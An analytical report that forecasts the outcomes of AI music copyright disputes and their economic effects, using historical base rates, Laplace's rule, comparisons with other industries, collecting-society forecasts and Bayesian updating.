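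Their dates can support a different conclusion. Including the CD, the gaps between successive technologies were 23, 42, 17, 16, 2, 4 and 16 years, ending with the first consumer AI music services in 2021. The median gap is 16 years, which would put the next technology around 2037. But the two short gaps came directly after Napster, so if AI is like the internet, its closest precedent is the six years after Napster, which brought two new services.

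The labels moved on from home taping and downloads because CDs and streaming earned them more money, not just because the technology was newer. A newer AI system might simply be added to the existing lawsuits, as happened when Universal and Sony extended their complaints to Suno's new models.

Rosenblatt and Singer suggest that legal actions and business deals may end the AI dispute instead. Deals could end it quickly for the companies that sign them, but anyone who doesn't sign would have to rely on the courts or Congress, which are slow.

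### Books, news, images and software

Music is unusual in having a few large owners of recordings and a century of collective licensing. Other creative industries have less of both:

| Industry | Who owns the rights | US collecting bodies | Typical claim against AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Three big label groups, many smaller labels and publishers | Several, mostly for performances and streaming | Copying recordings and lyrics for training |
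| Books | Authors or publishers, title by title | One main body, largely for copying by companies and universities | Copying for training, often from pirate sites |
| News | Each publisher, for most of its own articles | None like ASCAP | Copying for training, and answers that replace articles |
| Images | Agencies, film studios and millions of individuals | Small societies for visual artists | Copying for training, and output that resembles protected characters |
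| Software | Employers and contributors to open-source projects | None | Ignoring licence conditions, such as crediting the programmer |

The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors is the largest payment so far. Judge Alsup had ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not. The settlement compensated authors for piracy, at about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and did not set a price for permission to train. *What's Past is Prologue* (2025), the record of a panel discussion, quotes a reporter who called the settlement "generative AI's Napster moment", which led the panel to discuss Napster. However, Napster closed after it lost in court, while Anthropic kept growing after it settled.

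The price per book gives a rough yardstick for music, because the labels also accuse Suno of taking recordings unlawfully. At $3,000 each, the 60,202 recordings in the second suit against Suno would cost about $181 million, which is 2% of the legal maximum and about 3% of Suno's valuation.

Large news publishers have quickly licensed their work to AI companies, as the big labels did. The RIAA brief lists deals that the Associated Press, The Atlantic, Vox Media and Time made with OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, and one between The New York Times and Amazon in 2025. But copyright does not protect facts, so news publishers have a narrower claim than songwriters, and a small local paper has little to bargain with.

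The history of music licensing is a weaker guide to images, where most owners are individuals, and hardly a guide at all to open-source software. Open-source programmers already let anyone copy their code on certain conditions, so they have no lost sales to recover.

Lawyers disagree about whether licences could cover the material that a general AI model needs. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that robust markets for training licences already exist. Copyright Alliance seems right about music generators, which can get a large catalogue from a few companies, and Sag seems right about chatbots, which learn from millions of websites whose owners nobody could realistically contact one by one.

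The law carries over much better than the licensing does, because the same fair use test applies to every industry. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is considering whether OpenAI's training on books and news was fair use. His ruling will be the first by any court on news publishers' claims, according to Sag's *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in November 2026.

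The RIAA and NMPA, two of those outsiders, argue that a model copies bluegrass "to generate substitutes", according to *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle* (Cooke, 2026). The Justice Department has sided with OpenAI and told the judge that a ruling against fair use would "severely hamper" progress. Book, news and journal publishers had already backed the music publishers against Anthropic, according to STM's *Book, news, and journal publishers join with authors in amicus brief* (2026).

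A ruling for any of these industries could therefore change the odds for all of them. This means the AI disputes over books, news and images are not independent of the one over music, so adding them to the reference class would add much less information than adding the same number of independent cases. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, warns that a rule on market dilution would also affect cases outside AI.

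### Productivity and jobs in the wider economy

NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) calls the music industry a test case for an economy transformed by AI. Music is a reasonable test of who gets paid when AI learns from people's work, but a poor test of how AI will affect productivity or total employment.

Music is a limited guide to generative AI's economic effects, partly because US recorded-music revenue is only about 0.04% of GDP. A bigger problem is that copyright disputes decide who receives money, and a royalty can move billions of dollars between companies without changing how much anyone produces. Most workers also have nothing like a copyright to enforce. A bookkeeper whose employer replaces her with software can't sue the developer for training on ledgers like hers, and nobody needs to buy a licence from her.

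Electricity shows how different the timing can be. Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and that the big productivity gains came only in the 1920s.

The delay came from having to replace factories, which took decades, and had little to do with the law. A steam-powered factory had one engine that turned long shafts, and belts from the shafts drove every machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work and put up cheaper, single-storey buildings.

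The median time to legal resolution in Rosenblatt and Singer's six music disputes was 17.5 years. A forecaster who used that figure for electricity would have expected its effects to be clear by about 1900, some 20 years too early. AI could spread much faster, because companies can start using new software without constructing new buildings. But they may still have to reorganise their work before they gain much, and the history of music royalties can't be used to estimate how long that takes.

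Payroll data are a better guide to employment, although early studies found different results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours.

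The two results are compatible if employers cut hiring before they cut existing jobs, since the Danish study mostly followed people who were already employed. That would be the opposite of what happened with sound film, which put established cinema musicians out of work. Both studies cover the first two or three years of chatbots, when the models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so neither is a reliable guide to later effects.

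## What forecasts do the base rates give?

Laplace's rule, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century, turns a count of past cases into a probability. If something happened in *s* out of *n* comparable cases, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next one at

$$P = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This is the same as adding two imaginary cases to the real ones, one where the thing happened and one where it didn't. The formula comes from assuming that every true rate *p* between 0 and 1 was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases, and then averaging over *p* in the light of what happened:

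$$P = \frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Laplace's rule suits tiny samples because the plain fraction *s*/*n* too easily gives extreme probabilities. The four disputes since 1960 that Rosenblatt and Singer measured all ended within 18 years, so the plain fraction would give a 100% chance that the next one will too. Laplace's rule gives 83%. If 400 out of 400 disputes had ended within 18 years, it would give 99.8%.

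The rule pulls estimates towards 50%, so it overstates the chance of rare events and of events happening by a short deadline. With six cases, the lowest probability it can give is 12.5%. It would assign a one-in-eight chance to a dispute ending within a year, although the quickest of the six took eight years. Forecasters should treat its estimates as starting points.

### When will US law be resolved?

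Suppose the clock for AI music started in 2022.

1. The end of 2030 is 8 years later. One of the six measured disputes, over user uploads, had ended by that age, so the chance is (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 25%.
2. By the end of 2035, 13 years will have passed. Music files also took less time than that, which makes two of six and gives 37.5%.
3. By the end of 2040, 18 years will have passed. Streaming and home taping bring the count to four of six, or 62.5%.

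The dispute over AI music has already gone four years without a resolution. All six past disputes lasted longer than that, so the base rates include all of them. The table shows how the forecasts change with other choices.

| Cases | Clock starts | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six measured disputes | 2022 | 25% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| The same six | 2021 | 25% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
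| The same six | 2024 | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Four since 1960 | 2022 | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| Four since 1960 | 2024 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Eight, with later events and unresolved disputes | 2022 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Six, weighted by similarity to AI | 2022 | 28% | 40% | 65% |
| Six, treated as 2.4 independent cases | 2022 | 32% | 41% | 59% |

The starting date matters a lot. Rosenblatt and Singer mention two candidates, the consumer music generators Mubert and Boomy in 2021–22 and ChatGPT in November 2022. But they date older technologies from the point of mass use, and 2024 fits that rule better. In July 2024 Suno had 12 million users, who were making about 860,000 tracks a day, according to PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024). Even moving the start from 2022 to 2023 would halve the 2030 figure, because the dispute over user uploads took eight years and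 would no longer fit within the period.

The unresolved disputes over sampling, radio and file sharing have each lasted more than 18 years, so each counts as having missed all three deadlines, no matter when it ends. Including them lowers the 2040 figure from 62.5% to 40%.

Weighting the cases by similarity changes the forecasts little. The weights are the similarity scores that count copying triple, rescaled to add up to six. User uploads then count as 1.26 cases instead of one, which gives (1.26 + 1)/8, or 28%. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.3 between the cases, so they provide less evidence and every figure moves towards 50%.

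The schedule of the Suno case supports an estimate in the lower half of the 2030 range. Motions on fair use are due in June 2027. If the judge rules by the end of that year, an appeal takes 18 months, and the Supreme Court then takes as long as it did in Cox, the final ruling would come in early 2031. Another AI case could reach the Supreme Court sooner. Reasonable estimates are 20% by 2030, 40% by 2035 and 60% by 2040.

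These estimates are hard to score because nobody can tell on the day of a ruling whether a later one will change the law significantly. Waiting five years gives a workable test. The answer for 2030 is yes if the Supreme Court or Congress has decided the matter by then and no court or statute changes the law significantly before 2036.

### Four more questions

The same rule gives starting points for four questions that are easier to check. The last column shows these starting points adjusted by judgement for details the counts leave out.

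| Question | Count | Laplace's rule | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Congress create a statutory licence for AI training on music by the end of 2035? | 2 of 8 | 30% | 10% |
| Will real recorded-music revenue be higher in 2030 than in 2025? | 3 of 5 | 57% | 75% |
| Will Suno be an independent company at the end of 2030? | 1 of 6 | 25% | 35% |
| Will composers of production music suffer a lasting loss of work by 2030? | 3 of 4 | 67% | 80% |

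**The statutory licence.** Congress created a statutory licence within 13 years of a technology's arrival for two of the eight technologies, the player piano and records. One statute covered both, so a stricter count is one of seven, which gives a forecast of 22% under Laplace's rule of succession. None of the five technologies since 1960 got a licence that fast, and using only those five gives 14%. Streaming took 17 years.

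The adjusted figure is lower still because Congress has usually acted only when the companies that would pay had agreed to the terms, and AI developers still argue that they owe nothing. Rosenblatt and Singer decline to make predictions about legislation. Europe also seems to be heading for voluntary deals. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l'IA paieront-ils les auteurs pour leurs œuvres ?* that the French body that supervises collecting societies has recommended that seven of them jointly set the principles for their first AI licences.

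**Revenue.** Ten years after each technology arrived, US revenue was up in three cases (records, home taping and sampling) and down in two (radio and the internet). If we count the three internet technologies separately, revenue was up in three of seven cases, or 43%.

The current trend is much better than either count. Beach (2026), in *Music Industry Hits Record $31.7B as Artists Go Direct-to-Fan*, gives IFPI's growth figure for 2025 as 6.4%. If US inflation averages 2.5%, global revenue has to reach about $35.9 billion in 2030 to match 2025 in real terms. At 6.4% a year it would reach $43.2 billion, so AI would have to cut that by about 17% for revenue to fall short. Growth may slow, and at 4% a year a 7% cut would be enough. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*, the forecasting firm Futuresource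 expected growth of 7% a year from 2025 to 2028, as services turn from finding new subscribers to earning more from each one.

**Suno.** Of the six best-known internet challengers, only Spotify stayed in business as an independent company. YouTube survived, but Google bought it in 2006. Napster and YouTube both lost their independence within about two years of launch. Suno has already lasted longer than that, so its base rate leaves those two out and is one of four, or 25%.

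Suno has licences and far more revenue than Napster ever had, but it also faces billions of dollars in potential damages. Distribution may be another difficulty. PMP Strategy forecasts that the AI music people and businesses use in 2028 will be worth €16 billion, with €10 billion of that on existing streaming services and only €1 billion on new AI-based ones. If that is right, a generator would need Spotify or a similar company to reach most listeners, and a sale would be a natural outcome. Staying independent here includes a stock market listing but not a sale to a label or a technology company.

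**Production music** is the background music that libraries sell for advertisements, television and videos. Work fell in three of the four comparable niches with data (cinema musicians, big-city musicians after radio and local entertainers after television) and grew in the fourth (film actors). The radio evidence stops in 1930, so it can't show a lasting loss. Leaving it out gives two of three, or 60%. Economists tend to study occupations they suspect are shrinking, so the true rate is probably lower.

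The estimate should go back up somewhat because a client who wants 30 seconds of cheerful guitar doesn't need any particular song and can save a lot of money by using AI. The market's size is a poor measure of the effect on composers. The consultancy Goldmedia cites a forecast that sales of stock music will grow from $1.3 billion in 2022 to $2 billion in 2028, and expects AI to shift that money away from human composers without slowing the growth. A fair test would be whether inflation-adjusted payments to human composers of production music are at least a quarter lower in 2030 than in 2023, and are still that low in 2032. The obvious source for these figures is the accounts of a large collecting society that reports production music separately.

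### What the collecting societies forecast

Two studies have put numbers on songwriters' losses in 2028. Both took the same steps:

1. Divide songwriters' royalties by source, such as streaming, television and shops.
2. Project each source to 2028 as if generative AI did not exist.
3. Estimate the share of each that AI music will replace.
4. Subtract.

| | Goldmedia, January 2024 | PMP Strategy, December 2024 |
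|---|---|---|
| Who paid for it | GEMA and its French counterpart, SACEM | CISAC |
| Area | Germany and France | World |
| Projection without AI | Average growth from 2017 to 2022 | Historical growth and market trends |
| Source of the replacement rates | Interviews, research and the societies' data | More than 50 interviews, and workshops with collecting societies |
| Share at risk in 2028 | Up to 27% | 24% |
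| Loss in 2028 | €950 million | €4 billion |
| Cumulative loss | €2.7 billion | €10 billion |

The third step matters most, and in both studies it rests largely on the opinions of people in the business. PMP Strategy interviewed people from technology companies and streaming services as well as from the societies, so its figures are the closest here to an expert panel's forecast. But the societies, which would benefit from new AI laws, helped to validate the assumptions, and neither study gives a probability for its result. The agreement between the studies is weak evidence because they used the same method and many of their informants had the same interests.

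Both studies also assume that AI companies pay songwriters nothing. Goldmedia presented its 27% as a gap that no existing payment system would close. That was reasonable in 2024, but STIM has since licensed AI training, and GEMA has won against Suno in a lower court. CISAC announced the PMP Strategy results more confidently than the study did. The study describes revenue that AI "could" put at risk, whereas CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) states that AI "will enrich tech companies while substantially jeopardising the income of human creators".

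The 24% loss is measured against what songwriters would earn in 2028 without generative AI. Since €4 billion is 24% of about €17 billion, they would still collect about €13 billion that year. The shares reported in Schlinger (2026), *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, imply that their societies collected about €14 billion for music in 2025, including about €0.8 billion from the American MLC, which CISAC counted for the first time. If PMP Strategy's forecast is exactly right, songwriters' income will be roughly flat from 2025 to 2028 before inflation. That would be painful, but much milder than the slump after Napster. The study covers only songwriters, as Complete Music Update's *AI-generated music will suck €4 billion a year away from music creators* points out, so performers' losses would be additional.

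### How the forecasts are doing

PMP Strategy expected AI music to take about 5% of streaming revenue from human music in 2025. Late that year, Deezer estimated that AI tracks made up about 0.5% of its streams, and that most of those AI streams were fraudulent. If Deezer is typical, the forecast for 2025, the only year that can be checked so far, was at least ten times too high.

The study forecasts that AI music will earn about 20% of existing streaming services' revenue by 2028. Genuine listening to AI music made up at most 0.45% of Deezer's streams in April 2026, so that share would have to quadruple every year to reach 20% by 2028. That is unlikely but possible, since AI's total share of Deezer's streams at least doubled in six months.

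Streaming, however, accounts for only €0.9 billion of the forecast €4 billion loss. Most of the rest comes from background music on television, on social media and in shops, where Deezer's figures don't help. PMP Strategy expects AI to have 57% of that business market by 2028 and to replace about 22% of songwriters' income from television and radio.

The early figures for those sources are mixed. Television and radio royalties fell by about 3% in 2025, while royalties from live and background music rose by 7.7%. GEMA reported lower income from advertising and physical recordings, but growth in concerts and online services more than made up for it. Its finance chief blamed a difficult economic year. AI may have contributed, but advertising usually falls in a weak economy.

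Total royalties for all creative works rose by 11.3% in 2025, to €15.5 billion. Excluding the MLC, they rose by about 5.4%, less than in either of the two previous years. MIDiA estimates that publishers' revenue grew faster than that, by almost 10% to $12.2 billion (Schlinger, 2026, *Midia sieht starkes Wachstum im Music Publishing*).

That slowdown makes the forecast harder to test. If music royalties outside the MLC grow by 5.4% a year, they will reach about €15.5 billion in 2028, more than €1 billion below the study's figure for a world without AI. CISAC could then blame AI for a shortfall that had other causes. A simple test is whether the 2028 total, excluding the MLC, is above €15 billion, halfway between the study's figures with and without AI. There is perhaps a 60% chance that it will be.

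The forecast for AI companies' revenue looks much more accurate. PMP Strategy expected their music revenue to double every year, from about €0.1 billion in 2023 to €4 billion in 2028, which implies roughly €0.8 billion in 2026. Suno alone has reported $300 million a year, a figure that Zhang and colleagues cite. AI companies are therefore earning about as much as the study expected but taking far fewer listeners. The most likely explanation is that people pay Suno because they enjoy making songs, which few others then play.

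### What should change the estimates

New evidence should change a forecast according to how much likelier it is in a world where the answer turns out to be yes. The calculation uses odds, which are the chance of yes divided by the chance of no:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{event if yes})}{P(\text{event if no})}$$

For example, a 20% chance that the law is resolved by 2030 is equivalent to odds of 0.25. The Supreme Court agreeing to hear a case about AI training might be four times as likely if the law will be resolved by 2030 as if it won't. If the Court did agree, the odds would be multiplied by four to 1, which is a 50% chance. The factors below are judgements, but writing them down in advance makes it harder to overreact to a headline.

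| Forecast now | Event | Factor | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law resolved by 2030, 20% | Supreme Court takes an AI training case by the end of 2028 | 4 | 50% |
| | Suno's deadline for fair use motions slips into 2028 | ½ | 11% |
| Statutory licence by 2035, 10% | Music groups and AI developers back the same bill | 10 | 53% |
| | An appeals court holds that training on recordings is fair use | 1.5 | 14% |
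| Higher real revenue in 2030, 75% | IFPI reports a real fall in any year before 2029 | ¼ | 43% |
| | AI's share of genuine streams on Deezer passes 5% by 2028 | ½ | 60% |
| Suno independent in 2030, 35% | Suno settles with both Universal and Sony | 2.5 | 57% |
| | The judge rejects Suno's fair use defence | ⅓ | 15% |
| Lasting loss in production music, 80% | A large music library halves its commissions to composers | 3 | 92% |
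| | Real payments to these composers hold steady for two years | ¼ | 50% |

A fair use victory for Suno would barely change the forecast for a statutory licence, because only one of the rights owners' four main past defeats in court led quickly to such a licence. Suno's request to pause the labels' second suit should also have little effect on the forecasts, since the judge would decide fair use in the first suit either way.

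A forecaster shouldn't multiply all the factors together as events occur. If the judge rejects fair use and Suno then settles, the ruling probably caused the settlement, and the settlement's terms would matter more than either factor.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the answer is no and 0.64 if it is yes.

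Five questions are too few to show reliably whether the adjustments helped, even if the raw and adjusted figures are scored separately. If the adjusted figures are right, they should beat the raw ones by only about 0.02 on average, but the result of the production-music question alone can move the average by 0.12. More questions with early deadlines would help, and CISAC will probably publish the 2028 royalty total in late 2029.
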